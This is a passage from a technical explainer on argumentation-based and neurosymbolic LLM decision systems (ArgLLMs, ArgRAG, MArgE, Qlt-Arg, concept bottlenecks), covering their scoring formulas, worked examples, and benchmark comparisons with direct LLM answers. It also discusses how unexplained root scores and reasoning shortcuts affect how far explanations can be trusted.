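A side with no arguments has a combined strength of 0. Two supporters with strengths of 0.6 combine to 1 − 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.84. Let s be the combined strength of the supporters, a that of the attackers, and b the base score of the argument they address. Its final strength is:

If s is greater than a: b + (1 − b)(s − a)

If a is greater than s: b − b(a − s)

If they are equal: b

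The base score moves towards 1 or towards 0, and the gap between the two sides is the fraction of the remaining distance it moves. ArgLLMs label the claim true if its final strength is above 0.5 and false otherwise. Freedman and colleagues chose this threshold to suit the task and did not tune it. For questions with more than two answers, they suggest building a graph for each answer.

In the Kepler example, the supporter has a score of 0.85 and the attacker 0.70, so the gap is 0.15. With a root score of 0.5, the final strength is:

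0.5 + 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.575

But the published strength is 0.75. The formula gives that result only if the root score b satisfies b + 0.15(1 − b) = 0.75, which makes b about 0.71. The LLM presumably estimated this score itself. The two arguments then raised it by only about 0.04, and the claim would have passed the threshold without them.

The choice of root score therefore affects how much the arguments matter. If it is fixed at 0.5 and each side has one argument, the label depends only on which argument has the higher score. A supporter of 0.51 and an attacker of 0.50 produce the same label as scores of 0.99 and 0.01. If the LLM instead estimates the root score at 0.9, the claim is labelled false only if the attackers' combined strength exceeds the supporters' by at least 0.44. The graph shows the 0.9 without any reason for it, so an unexplained judgement by the LLM can determine the label.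 Estimated root scores were nevertheless usually more accurate than fixed ones in Freedman and colleagues' tests.

The formula always gives the same result for the same graph, but a second run may produce a different graph. Freedman and colleagues let the LLM choose its words with some randomness, so it can write different arguments or score them differently.

### Adding a second layer

ArgLLMs can also attack and support the arguments themselves. With two layers, each of the first two arguments gets its own supporter and attacker, which makes seven arguments including the claim. The formula starts with the outermost arguments, which keep their base scores, and works inwards.

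Suppose the LLM added these arguments about Kepler, with invented scores:

| First-layer argument | New supporter | New attacker |
|---|---|---|
| The works were once controversial (0.85) | The Church objected to the idea that the Earth moves (0.40) | A controversial book is not necessarily a banned one (0.80) |
| Precise records were not available (0.70) | A claim about a historical ban needs documents (0.60) | Some lists of banned books survive (0.30) |

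The argument about controversy weakens, and the one about records becomes stronger:

Controversy: 0.85 − 0.85 × (0.80 − 0.40) = 0.51

Records: 0.70 + 0.30 × (0.60 − 0.30) = 0.79

The case against the claim is now stronger than the case for it by 0.28. With a root score of 0.5, the claim's strength falls to 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.28, or 0.36, and the label changes to false. With a root score of 0.71, the strength is 0.71 − 0.71 × 0.28, or 0.51, and the label is still true. The same six arguments with the same scores can therefore produce opposite labels, depending on how the system sets the root score.

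*Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making* (Han, Xiong and Ma, 2026) describes a real case in which the second layer changed the result. The paper's system, Qnt-Arg, had to judge whether, in a debate on performance-enhancing drugs in sport, the side in favour gained more audience support than the side against. A separate model gave this claim a root score of 0.385. An LLM then wrote arguments from the perspective of each debater, and replies to those arguments. In two of the replies, it questioned whether emotional anecdotes from the opposing side would win over undecided voters. Those two replies raised the claim's strength from 0.492 to 0.526, which changed the label from false to the correct label, true.

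Qnt-Arg also scores an argument's truth and relevance separately, while ArgLLMs combine them in one score. For example, "Kepler was born in what is now Germany" is true but almost irrelevant to a claim about a ban in Spain. In Qnt-Arg, the argument could have a base score of 0.95 for its truth, and its link to the claim could have a weight of 0.10 for its relevance. The formula multiplies the two, so the argument would count as only 0.095. The separate scores also let a reader who disagrees see whether to dispute the argument's truth or its relevance.

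### The quadratic energy formula

Quadratic energy, which Nico Potyka introduced in 2018, is another gradual semantics. It adds up the strengths of the supporters and subtracts those of the attackers. This total is called the energy, E. The final strength is:

b + (1 − b) × h(E) − b × h(−E)

Here h(x) is x² / (1 + x²) if x is positive and 0 otherwise, so only one of the two terms can change the base score. The strength rises towards 1 if supporters outweigh attackers and falls towards 0 if attackers outweigh supporters.

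Unlike DF-QuAD, quadratic energy squares the total, so small differences have little effect. In the Kepler example, E is 0.15 and h(E) is 0.0225 / 1.0225, or about 0.022, so a root score of 0.5 rises only to 0.511, compared with 0.575 under DF-QuAD.

Quadratic energy also adds strengths together, whereas DF-QuAD's combined strength can never exceed 1. This difference can reverse a decision. Suppose three supporters have strengths of 0.4 each, one attacker has a strength of 0.8, and the root score is 0.5. Under DF-QuAD, the supporters combine to 1 − 0.6³, or 0.784, just under the attacker's 0.8. The claim's strength is then 0.492, so it counts as false. Under quadratic energy, E is 1.2 − 0.8, or 0.4, and the claim's strength is about 0.57, so it counts as true. Both calculations are correct, but the formulas differ in how many weak reasons it takes to outweigh a strong one, and a person disputing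 the decision may reasonably object to either approach.

DF-QuAD can also reach a point where new arguments have no effect. Once one supporter has a strength of 1, the supporters' combined strength is 1, and more supporters cannot raise it. In *ArgRAG*, Zhu, Potyka and colleagues (2025) prefer quadratic energy partly because it avoids this problem, though they acknowledge that it lacks a formal property that DF-QuAD has.

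### Taking arguments from documents

An ArgLLM writes arguments from what the LLM learned in training, so it can invent a reason and then give it a high score. ArgRAG instead takes its arguments from documents. It adapts retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search program finds passages relevant to a question and an LLM reads them before it answers. In ArgRAG, the LLM labels the passages, and a formula produces the answer.

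The search program first finds five or ten passages. The LLM labels each one as supporting the claim, contradicting it or irrelevant, and ArgRAG discards the irrelevant ones. The LLM then identifies which of the remaining passages support or contradict each other. These links run in both directions. The claim and every passage have a base score of 0.5, so the LLM doesn't assign any scores.

One of Zhu and colleagues' examples is the claim that drinking coffee improves cognitive performance. Passage 1 reports that caffeine improves attention and speeds up reactions, and passage 2 reports that moderate coffee drinking improves attention. Passage 3 reports that caffeine does not improve reaction time. The LLM discarded two more passages, about Alzheimer's disease and antioxidants, as irrelevant.

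Passages 1 and 2 support each other, so ArgRAG cannot calculate the strength of one before the other. It starts every argument at 0.5 and adjusts all the strengths together in small steps until they settle. They settled at 0.52 for passage 1, 0.61 for passage 2 and 0.39 for passage 3. The energy of the claim was therefore 0.52 + 0.61 − 0.39, or 0.74, which gave it a strength of 0.67. ArgRAG labels a claim true if its strength is at least 0.5, so it labelled this one true.

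The claim's strength depends heavily on the labels. If the LLM had labelled the passages about Alzheimer's disease and antioxidants as supporting the claim, without linking them to other passages, the strength would have been about 0.88. A reader can at least spot this kind of error easily by comparing the label with the passage.

Equal base scores are simple but crude, since a careful review of the research starts with the same score as an anonymous post. If the LLM finds no links between the passages, they all stay at 0.5 and the decision becomes a vote, in which three supporting passages beat two contradicting ones whatever their quality. A tie leaves the claim at exactly 0.5, which ArgRAG counts as true but an ArgLLM would count as false.

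ArgRAG can also turn the graph into a sentence by naming an argument's strongest supporter and strongest attacker. Zhu and colleagues give the example that passage 3 is rejected because of passage 2. But the published strengths fit the formula only if passage 1, not passage 2, attacks passage 3. That also makes more sense, because passages 1 and 3 conflict on reaction time. The mistake is probably a slip in the paper, but someone given only the sentence would challenge the wrong passage.

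If the LLM labels every passage irrelevant, ArgRAG prompts it to judge whether the claim is true without giving it any evidence. The formula is then not used, and there is no graph to inspect. An organisation that uses a system like this should tell people whether the decision about them came from the formula or directly from the LLM.

### Combining arguments from several models

*MArgE* (Ng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) collects arguments from three small LLMs. Each LLM writes up to three arguments about the claim and chooses whether they support or attack it. It can then write up to three more about each of those arguments. An ArgLLM instead prompts its LLM for one argument on each side, which may encourage it to produce an argument even for a side that has no good ones.

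MArgE then merges the three trees. The simplest method keeps every argument, but LLMs trained on similar text may well make the same point in different words. Under DF-QuAD, one argument with a strength of 0.6 counts as 0.6, but three copies count as 1 − 0.4³, or 0.936. A second method uses a small neural network to measure how similar the arguments are in meaning, and merges those whose similarity is above a set threshold. This reduces double counting but adds another judgement that the final graph does not explain. Similarity measures can also give high scores to sentences that disagree, such as "Spain banned the book" and "Spain never banned the book".

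A fourth model, GPT-4o mini, scores each argument for relevance, factuality and ambiguity by choosing one of seven labels from "certain" to "uncertain". MArgE converts these labels into fixed numbers. The root score is either 0.5 or a number converted from a label on a five-step scale from "true" to "false". DF-QuAD then calculates the final strength, and MArgE labels the claim true if that strength is at least 0.5.

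Using a separate model to score the arguments means no LLM scores its own. In one example, a claim about Americans going to college, GPT-4o mini gave two of the arguments scores of only 0.05, so they had almost no effect. The claim's final strength was 0.837, and MArgE correctly labelled it true. When GPT-4o mini reasoned about the claim on its own, it gave considerations on both sides and wrongly labelled the claim false.

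*ART* (Wadhwa, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) gives a model an even larger role. It also builds a tree of supporting and attacking arguments, but a judge model determines their strength by comparing them in pairs. A reader can see which argument won each comparison but can't recalculate the result from a formula, because the result depends on the judge model's decisions.

### Letting a model answer after the procedure

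ArgLLMs, ArgRAG and MArgE normally derive the label from a number that anyone can recalculate. ArgCheck and LLM-ASPIC+ instead use Dung's grounded extension to decide which arguments to accept, then pass the result to an LLM, which gives the final answer.

| System | Where the arguments come from | What settles conflicts between them | What gives the final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArgLLMs | One LLM | Scores from the same LLM, and DF-QuAD | A threshold of 0.5 |
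| ArgRAG | Retrieved passages | Links labelled by an LLM, and quadratic energy | A threshold of 0.5, or an LLM if no passage is relevant |
| MArgE | Several LLMs | Scores from another LLM, and DF-QuAD | A threshold of 0.5 |
| ArgCheck | Collected evidence | Priorities between sources, and the grounded extension | An LLM |
| LLM-ASPIC+ | Rules and facts | Preferences between rules, and the grounded extension | An LLM |

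LLM-ASPIC+ is based on ASPIC+, a framework that builds arguments out of facts and rules. Some of its rules are strict and have no exceptions, and others are defeasible, meaning that they hold unless something overrides them. A preference between two rules can determine which of two conflicting arguments defeats the other. *BoardgameQA* (2023) tests this kind of reasoning with questions that contain contradictory information and preferences that settle which information to believe. In real cases, such a preference might favour the more credible source or the more recent one.

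The airline's refund policy works the same way. If the airline refuses to let a passenger board, the general rule gives an argument against a refund and the exception gives one for it. The arguments attack each other, so without a preference the grounded extension would contain neither, as with Nixon. If the exception takes priority over the general rule, only its attack succeeds, and the grounded extension contains the argument for a refund but not the one against it. Unlike with ARc, nobody has to rewrite the general rule, but the system still has to extract the right preference from the text, because the reverse preference would produce an equally definite decision against the refund.

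ArgCheck applies a similar procedure to evidence in fact-checking. According to Han and colleagues, it uses priorities between sources to identify which evidence to accept, and an LLM then makes the judgement.

Han and colleagues built a similar system, Qlt-Arg, in which a model scores the credibility of each retrieved passage. If two passages contradict each other, the more credible one attacks the other, and if their scores are equal, neither attacks. One test question was whether a very spicy pepper had burned a hole through a man's oesophagus. A CNET headline described a burn, but the article beneath it attributed the tear to vomiting, as did a correction in *Time*. An LLM that only read the passages answered yes. Qlt-Arg gave the article text a credibility score of 0.62 and the headline 0.40, so the text attacked the headline. The grounded extension contained the text and the correction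 but not the headline. Given this information, the LLM correctly answered no.

However, the LLM in Qlt-Arg receives all the passages, including the rejected ones, with their credibility scores and a list of which ones are in the grounded extension. It can follow the list, give it little weight or rely on a rejected passage. The RLIE experiments had the same problem when Yang and colleagues gave an LLM a set of weighted rules and let it make the final decision. In the pepper case, the grounded extension faithfully explains why the procedure rejected the headline, but does not show why the LLM answered no. A person could prove that an accepted passage is unreliable and have it removed from the grounded extension, but the LLM could still give the same answer.

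## Tests of whether the arguments improve or determine the decision

An argument graph shows how a set of scores becomes a decision. But the decision may be no more accurate than the LLM's direct answer, and it might have been the same without any arguments. Researchers can test both possibilities by removing parts of a system and measuring how often the decision is still correct.

### The original ArgLLM tests

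Freedman and colleagues tested ArgLLMs on three sets of 500 claims, half true and half false. TruthfulClaim covers common misconceptions, StrategyClaim requires combining several facts, and MedClaim comes from medical board exams. They ran seven LLMs on all three sets and GPT-4o on the medical claims only. Most of these models were small and all are now old, so the differences between methods are more useful than the accuracy figures.

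Freedman and colleagues tested four versions of their method, with one or two layers of arguments and either a fixed or an estimated root score. They compared these with three simpler methods, in which the LLM labelled the claim true or false, gave its confidence in the claim from 0% to 100%, or reasoned step by step before answering.

The confidence method's prompt is almost identical to the one that estimates the root score, so its results show how accurate an ArgLLM would be if it discarded its arguments and kept only the root score. The table gives averages of the published results for seven models on three sets of claims.

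| Method | Seven models, average accuracy | GPT-4o, medical claims |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 66.4% | 85% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 68.1% | 85% |
| Confidence in the claim | 65.7% | 82% |
| ArgLLM, root fixed at 0.5, one layer | 60.4% | 74% |
| ArgLLM, root fixed at 0.5, two layers | 61.6% | 76% |
| ArgLLM, estimated root, one layer | 66.0% | 83% |
| ArgLLM, estimated root, two layers | 65.4% | 80% |

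ArgLLMs came close to the accuracy of the simpler methods only when the LLM also estimated the root score. Even then, one layer of arguments raised accuracy by just 0.3 percentage points over the root score alone. The arguments raised accuracy in nine of the 21 combinations of model and claim set, lowered it in six and left it unchanged in six. When the root score was fixed, the arguments did better than chance but clearly worse than asking the LLM directly.

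An earlier experiment, which Freedman and colleagues ran to choose their prompts, is more favourable to the arguments. With the prompts they chose, accuracy was 65.0% for the root score alone and 67.5% with arguments. But this experiment used only two models, and 67.5% was the highest result among nine combinations of prompts, so the experiment probably overstates the benefit of the arguments.

The root score also matters most in MArgE, which combines arguments from several small LLMs. Ng and colleagues found that accuracy rose by 13.3 percentage points on average when GPT-4o mini scored the claim in addition to the arguments. On TruthfulClaim, it rose from 71.5% to 83.7%. No other design choice they compared changed average accuracy by more than about one point.

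MArgE was more accurate than GPT-4o mini answering on its own on TruthfulClaim, where GPT-4o mini was right 80.2% of the time, and slightly more accurate on StrategyClaim (80.4% compared with 79.4%). It was less accurate on MedClaim (73.3% compared with 76.0%). A stricter test would compare MArgE with the scores GPT-4o mini gives the claims themselves, without the arguments. In the ArgLLM tests, GPT-4o mini's confidence alone gave accuracies of 79%, 74% and 71% on the three sets. MArgE's arguments may therefore have added a few percentage points, although the two studies used different prompts and scoring scales.

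Ng and colleagues also compared MArgE with a free debate, in which one small LLM defended the correct answer, another opposed it and GPT-4o mini judged. On TruthfulClaim, the judge was right 84.2% of the time when Llama defended the correct answer against Phi, but only 59.4% when they swapped sides. MArgE reached 81.8% with the same two models, and it doesn't depend on assigning the correct side to the more persuasive model, which would require already knowing the answer.

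### Predicting who won a debate

Han and colleagues ran a more recent test on 2,186 instances from six collections of debates, including Supreme Court arguments, Wikipedia discussions about deleting articles and attempts to change somebody's mind online. Each system read a debate and judged a claim about its outcome, such as that the side in favour had won. The correct label was what the judges, audience or participants decided, even if the other side had the better case.

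DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote and scored the arguments. Han and colleagues also used a decision model, which returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers instead of writing text. In the full version of their system, Qnt-Arg, the decision model supplied the root score.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek, direct answer | 74.38% |
| DeepSeek, majority of five answers | 76.44% |
| Decision model, direct answer | 76.99% |
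| ArgLLM, root fixed at 0.5, one layer | 65.69% |
| ArgLLM, root fixed at 0.5, two layers | 64.64% |
| Qnt-Arg, root from the decision model | 78.41% |
| Qnt-Arg, root from DeepSeek | 75.30% |
| Qnt-Arg, root fixed at 0.5 | 74.75% |
| Qnt-Arg, root fixed at 0.5, truth and relevance in one score | 72.37% |

Qnt-Arg was about 13 points more accurate than ArgLLM, but only part of that lead comes from better arguments, because ArgLLM ran with a neutral root and one combined score for each argument's truth and relevance. With the same restrictions and two layers, Qnt-Arg's accuracy was 72.37% and ArgLLM's was 64.64%. Most of the remaining difference probably comes from Qnt-Arg's speaker-based arguments, which follow the actual debate more closely.

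Qnt-Arg did about as well as DeepSeek's direct answer when it used separate scores for truth and relevance but kept a neutral root. This is a better result for argumentation than in the original ArgLLM tests, where a neutral root always lowered the average. The rest of Qnt-Arg's accuracy came from the decision model's root score, which was right 76.99% of the time on its own. The arguments therefore added 1.42 percentage points, or 31 of 2,186 instances.

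Those gains came from cases in which the decision model was unsure. When it gave one answer a probability of at least 80%, the arguments corrected 25 errors and introduced 33. The published percentages imply that there were about 1,270 such cases, so the arguments changed fewer than 5% of the labels. In the other 900 or so cases, they corrected about 39 more errors than they introduced.

Han and colleagues also gave DeepSeek the finished graph, including the scores and the decision model's root score, and let it choose the label. DeepSeek's accuracy was 75.07%, compared with 78.41% for the formula. The LLM was worse than a fixed calculation at combining the information, as in most of the tests of weighted rules with RLIE.

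A second layer of arguments makes an explanation much longer but does not reliably make the decision more accurate. With it, Qnt-Arg got two more of 2,186 instances right, while ArgLLM's accuracy fell by about one percentage point. In MArgE, the second layer raised accuracy slightly when GPT-4o mini scored the claim and lowered it slightly when the claim's initial score was fixed, the reverse of the pattern in the original ArgLLM tests.

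### Arguments taken from retrieved passages

ArgRAG fixes every base score at 0.5, so the root score can't contain a hidden verdict. Zhu and colleagues tested it on public health claims, using passages from Wikipedia, and on claims by US presidential candidates, using discussions from Reddit. With GPT-4.1 mini and ten passages, ArgRAG was right about 89.8% of the health claims. The same LLM was right about 67.0% when it read the passages and answered directly, and 83.8% when it answered without them. For the political claims, ArgRAG was right about 80.4%, compared with 71.6% for the LLM with passages and 72.5% without them.

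In these tests, the passages made the LLM's direct answers worse. ArgRAG avoids some of this harm by discarding irrelevant passages. Some of its accuracy may therefore come from cases in which no passages remain and the LLM answers on its own, rather than from the arguments. But the arguments also seem to contribute, because accuracy was higher when the graph included links between passages than when it included only their links to the claim, particularly for the political claims.

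Han and colleagues got the opposite result with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. They gave every method the same passages from three fact-checking datasets. The table shows each method's accuracy when given ten passages per claim or question.

| Method | CONFACT | AVeriTeC | DeepFact-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek without passages | 78.56% | 68.00% | 84.00% |
| DeepSeek with passages | 78.23% | 78.00% | 83.00% |
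| Decision model with passages | 76.27% | 80.00% | 86.00% |
| ArgRAG | 68.69% | 62.31% | 79.50% |
| Qlt-Arg on every case | 80.33% | 77.89% | 82.00% |
| Qlt-Arg only when it rejects a passage | 78.40% | 80.50% | 84.00% |

ArgRAG was less accurate than DeepSeek's direct answer from the same passages on all three datasets, and also when Han and colleagues used five passages. Adding estimated scores for the passages and weights for their links made ArgRAG more accurate on AVeriTeC, but still less accurate than the direct answer. The passages reduced DeepSeek's own accuracy little or not at all, and on AVeriTeC they raised it by ten points. ArgRAG may therefore help most when poor passages easily mislead an LLM, and may lower accuracy when the LLM can already judge passages well.

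Qlt-Arg did better, but its accept-or-reject step often had no effect. The grounded extension contains every passage when no passage attacks another, which happened in 73.11% of cases in CONFACT, 81.91% in AVeriTeC and 93.50% in DeepFact-Bench. In those cases, the LLM received a list that marked every passage as acceptable, which gave it no basis for choosing between them.

On CONFACT, Qlt-Arg beat the decision model by 8.54 points when it rejected at least one passage and by 2.47 points when it accepted them all. The larger gain is consistent with rejecting passages being helpful. But DeepSeek, rather than the decision model, produced Qlt-Arg's final answers, so part of both gains may reflect DeepSeek's better performance on this dataset.

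The results are clearer in a test that used DeepSeek throughout. With the passages alone, its accuracy on CONFACT was 78.23%. Adding only the list of accepted passages lowered this to 76.72%, while adding only the credibility scores left it almost unchanged at 78.52%. Adding both raised it to 80.33%. Judging from the percentages, there were roughly 600 questions, so DeepSeek answered about a dozen more correctly with both additions than with the passages alone.

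Han and colleagues then used Qlt-Arg only when it rejected a passage, and otherwise used DeepSeek's direct answer. This version beat DeepSeek's direct answers on all three datasets, by 0.17 to 3.08 points depending on the dataset and number of passages. On DeepFact-Bench, however, it skipped the argumentation step for more than nine in ten claims.

### How reliable the argument scores are

*Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification Methods in Argumentative Large Language Models* (Zhou, Dejl et al., 2025) compared the usual way of scoring arguments, asking the LLM for its confidence, with three more elaborate methods. These methods measure how closely ten samples from the LLM agree in meaning, on the assumption that they will agree less when the LLM lacks the relevant knowledge.

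Asking the LLM for a confidence was the most accurate method, or tied for most accurate, in 25 of the 36 combinations of model, claim set and ArgLLM version, and was never significantly worse than the best method. The consistency methods probably did badly because an LLM can repeat a bad argument or find several different good ones. Zhou and colleagues ran each experiment only once and used fairly small models.

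Their results also show that an estimated root can hide poor argument scores. For Gemma 2 on TruthfulClaim, one consistency method gave an accuracy of 51.6% with a fixed root, which is close to guessing. With an estimated root, accuracy was 74.6%, slightly higher than the 73.2% achieved with scores from direct prompting. For GPT-4o mini, accuracy with another method rose similarly, from 51.2% to 72.2%, but direct prompting reached 81.6%, so the poor argument scores lowered accuracy somewhat in that case. In each case, the reader would receive a graph with precise-looking scores, whether or not those scores were informative.

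A claim's final strength may be a poor estimate of the probability that the claim is true. Zhou and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the final strength and the truth (1 for true claims and 0 for false ones). Lower is better, and always answering 0.5 would score 0.25. For Llama 3.1 on StrategyClaim, with one layer and direct prompting, estimating the root hardly changed accuracy (59.4% to 60.0%) but worsened the Brier score from 0.239 to 0.324, so many of its strong verdicts must have been wrong. For GPT-4o mini on TruthfulClaim, estimating the root improved the Brier score from 0.170 to 0.135.

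Overall accuracy is fairly stable between runs. Ng and colleagues ran each version of MArgE three times, and the standard deviation of its accuracy was never more than 1.9 percentage points. But two runs can be equally accurate while getting different claims wrong, which matters to anyone affected by the decision on one of those claims.

*Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation* (Freedman, Dejl and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence by having an LLM score reworded versions of the same argument. With Qwen3-8B, the average variance was 0.013, or a typical deviation of about 0.11. If the two scores in the Kepler example (0.85 and 0.70) varied independently by that amount and the root were fixed at 0.5, rewording the arguments would reverse the label in roughly one case in six.

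Different LLMs also disagree about which arguments are strong. In *GRASP* (Misra, Orvieto and colleagues, 2026), six LLMs ranked the arguments in machine-written debates on 50 topics. Their rankings had an average correlation of only 0.31 to 0.34 on Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation rose to about 0.62 when the LLMs instead scored how strongly each argument attacked each of the others, and a formula calculated the rankings from those scores. Narrow questions may be easier to answer consistently, but combining hundreds of scores also smooths out individual errors. Agreement does not make the rankings right. The formula measures how well an argument withstands attacks from the others, not whether it is true, and its results did not correlate with how convincing people found the arguments.

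### Training the scores with a neutral root

In the same 2026 paper, Freedman and colleagues tried to improve the argument scores so that the system would not need an estimated root. They fixed the root at 0.5 and allowed the LLM to write several arguments on each side. The system labels a claim true if its final strength is at least two thirds, false if it is at most one third, and uncertain in between.

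Nobody knows the correct score for an argument, so the scorer was trained on the correct labels for claims. The formula calculates a claim's strength from the arguments' current scores, and training adjusts the scorer to bring that strength closer to 1 for true claims, 0 for false ones and 0.5 for uncertain ones. This works because we can calculate from the formula how a small change in each argument's score would change the claim's strength.

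On 750 claims divided equally between true, false and uncertain, Qwen3-8B was right 63.5% of the time when it answered directly. Accuracy was 55.5% with arguments that all had a score of 0.5, and 58.5% when Qwen scored the arguments itself. The best of the trained scorers reached 67.7%, compared with 65.9% for a version of Qwen trained to give the label directly. The uncertain claims came from a different dataset from the true and false ones, so the scorer may have partly learned to recognise controversial topics. On real-world claims from AVeriTeC, where all three labels came from the same source, the same scorer's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on each label) was 46.0%, close to the 45.4% for direct answers without training and below the 48.5% for the best direct answers with training.

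Training can also improve decisions while making the scores less meaningful to a reader as measures of argument quality. Freedman and colleagues had GPT-5 write sets of four arguments, ordered from best to worst, and checked whether the scorers ranked them the same way. The rank correlation was 0.878 for Qwen's original scores but only 0.709 for the most accurate scorer, which was right 67.7% of the time. Adding training on rankings and rewordings raised the correlation to 0.921 but lowered accuracy on the 750 claims to 58.4%.

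### What an unexplained root score means for the explanation

An estimated root score is the LLM's own rating of the claim, so a graph that starts from one may give no reasons for the main cause of the decision. For example, telling someone who was refused a loan that "the model initially rated your application 0.2" doesn't explain why the model gave that rating.

A reader can check whether the arguments changed the label by comparing the root score with the final strength. If both are on the same side of the threshold, the label would have been the same without the arguments. This was true of more than 95% of the debates where the decision model was confident. The arguments are still relevant in these cases because stronger objections could have reversed the label, but presenting them as the reasons for the label would be misleading.

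Freedman and colleagues reply that accuracy does not capture the main benefit of ArgLLMs. If an ArgLLM is right as often as an LLM that reasons step by step, people also gain arguments they can inspect and a calculation that always produces the stated result. This is a good case for a system that is equally accurate and whose arguments determine its decisions, but no version in the original tests quite met both conditions. The versions with similar accuracy depended on the root score, and those that relied on the arguments alone were about five or six points less accurate than asking the LLM directly.

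Later systems support the reply better. Qnt-Arg with a neutral root did as well as DeepSeek's direct answers about debates, and the trained scorer with a neutral root did better than Qwen's direct answers on the 750 claims. In both systems, the label depended entirely on the arguments and their scores, although nothing explained the individual scores. An organisation that could use the decision model would still lose about two percentage points by choosing Qnt-Arg with a neutral root instead. That loss could be acceptable if people can use the arguments to find and correct some of the remaining errors.

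## Programs that depend on facts read by a neural model

In one family of systems, a neural network reads facts from an image or a text, such as whether a traffic light was red or a flight operated, and a program works out the decision from them. These facts are called neural predicates, though many researchers also call them concepts or symbols. They are easier to check than an argument's score, because people who dispute the score have nothing to check it against, while someone can find out whether the flight operated.

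### Tracing a wrong answer to one misread object

Stein, Velingker and colleagues (2025), in *The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models*, give an example from CLEVR, a collection of questions about pictures of simple objects. The question asked for the material of a green cylinder that was the same size as a yellow metal cube. Gemini 2.0 Flash identified the objects and their properties, and a program worked out the answer. The question requires steps like these:

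1. Find the yellow metal cube.
2. Look up its size.
3. Find the green cylinder of that size.
4. Return the cylinder's material.

The system answered "rubber", but the cylinder was metal. Stein and colleagues inspected the program's input facts and found that Gemini had misidentified the cylinder as rubber. Changing that one entry to metal and rerunning the program would correct the answer. If Gemini had answered the question directly, there would have been no such entry to correct.

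The same design works for text. *SCOPE* (Mazza and Levi, 2026) turns a written policy into a Python program that calls a small LLM to answer narrow questions. One task is to check whether a customer-service agent made the right decision about escalating a conversation. Under the policy, the agent should escalate once the customer has raised the same unresolved request at least three times. An LLM that applies the policy directly has to find the repeats, count them and check whether there are at least three. A program can call the LLM on one message at a time and count the repeats in code. On this task, GPT-5.4 nano was 56% accurate when asked directly and 82% accurate with a SCOPE program.

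SCOPE also gives more consistent answers. Another task was to identify which items on a screen a user was referring to. Two open-weight models that ran a SCOPE program changed their answer at least once in five runs for 5% to 7% of cases. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which applied the policy directly, did so for 37% and 26%. The two larger models were also slightly less accurate on this task, although they did better than the program on some others.

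For each decision, SCOPE records every question, the exact text given to the LLM and the LLM's answer. Somebody who disagrees with the decision can look for a wrong answer but will not find a reason for it, because the small LLM returns only a label.

### Checkpoints

A checkpoint is a point in a decision where a person can inspect a value and change it before the system continues. *Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models* (Yang, 2026) sets two conditions for a checkpoint. People must be able to understand the value without special tools, and the rest of the computation must depend on it, so that a change carries through to later steps. Chain-of-thought text is readable but does not reliably meet the second condition, because an LLM may give the same answer after someone edits a step.

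Yang's example, from September 2026, is a system that handles refund requests. The checkpoint is at the refund amount because a mistake there is costly for the company. Suppose a customer asks for a refund on two tickets at €90 each, but the network misses the second ticket and the program sets the refund at €90. An employee who compares this amount with the customer's email can change it to €180 before the system pays.

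An employee who sees only the amount can't tell whether the network misread the email or the program applied the wrong rule. Yang argues for several checkpoints for this reason, but does not test such a design. A second checkpoint, at the number of tickets, would expose the misreading. The customer may also need different checkpoints than the company does. If the system refuses a refund because it recorded that the customer missed the flight, the customer needs to see and correct that record.

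A concept bottleneck model has one layer of intermediate results that people can check. A network scores an image for concepts that people have named, such as "sphere" or "red", and a simple formula, usually a weighted sum, turns the scores into a decision. If a user corrects a score, the formula recalculates the decision. The network normally learns the concepts from images labelled by experts, which is expensive, so some developers use a vision-language model (a network trained on both images and text) to label the images instead.

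In *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) tested three designs of this kind on three datasets. The vision-language models' labels sometimes differed considerably from the experts' labels, even when experts had written the concept descriptions. In many cases the systems still reached correct verdicts from poor concepts, so accurate verdicts did not reliably indicate good concepts.

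### Right decisions from wrong facts

A system can reach a right decision from a wrong fact by accident, and training can make this systematic. Developers often have the correct decision for each training example but no labels for the facts behind it. Training then adjusts the network to make the program's decisions correct, whether or not the network reads the facts correctly. A reasoning shortcut occurs when the decisions become accurate but the facts don't mean what their names suggest.

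Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, use the example of a self-driving car with the rule that it must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. The network can learn to report pedestrians as red lights:

| On the road | Intended reading | Shortcut reading | Decision from either reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Neither | Neither | Go |
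| Red light | Red light | Red light | Stop |
| Pedestrian | Pedestrian | Red light | Stop |
| Both | Both | Red light | Stop |

The decisions are correct in every row, so more training examples of the same kind would not reveal the problem. But when the car stops for a pedestrian, its explanation is that it saw a red light. The shortcut becomes dangerous when developers reuse the network in an ambulance, which may pass red lights in an emergency but must still stop for pedestrians. In the third row, the ambulance would fail to stop for the pedestrian.

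Marconato, Vergari and colleagues also show how to count the possible shortcuts. Let g be what is on the road, α(g) what the network reports, and β the rule that turns a report into a decision. A reading α fits the training data if β(α(g)) = β(g) for every situation g in the data. The number of shortcuts is the number of readings that fit, minus one for the intended reading.

In the car example, only the report "neither" leads to "go", so the network must report an empty road correctly. The other three situations (a red light, a pedestrian or both) all require "stop", and any of the three corresponding reports leads to it. The network can therefore assign any of these reports to each of the three situations, which makes 3 × 3 × 3, or 27, readings that give the correct decisions. One is intended and 26 are shortcuts. If each of the four situations required a different action, there would be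 no shortcuts, because every wrong report would produce a wrong decision.

This count depends on the rule and the data, so developers can estimate it before training. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to symmetries in the rules, such as two facts that can be swapped without changing any result. "Pedestrian" and "red light" can be swapped in the car's rule but not in the ambulance's.

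In *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026) describe a more extreme example, a network that reads three pictures of handwritten digits. It is trained only on the rule that the first two digits must add up to the third. The network can satisfy this rule by reading every picture as zero, since 0 + 0 = 0.

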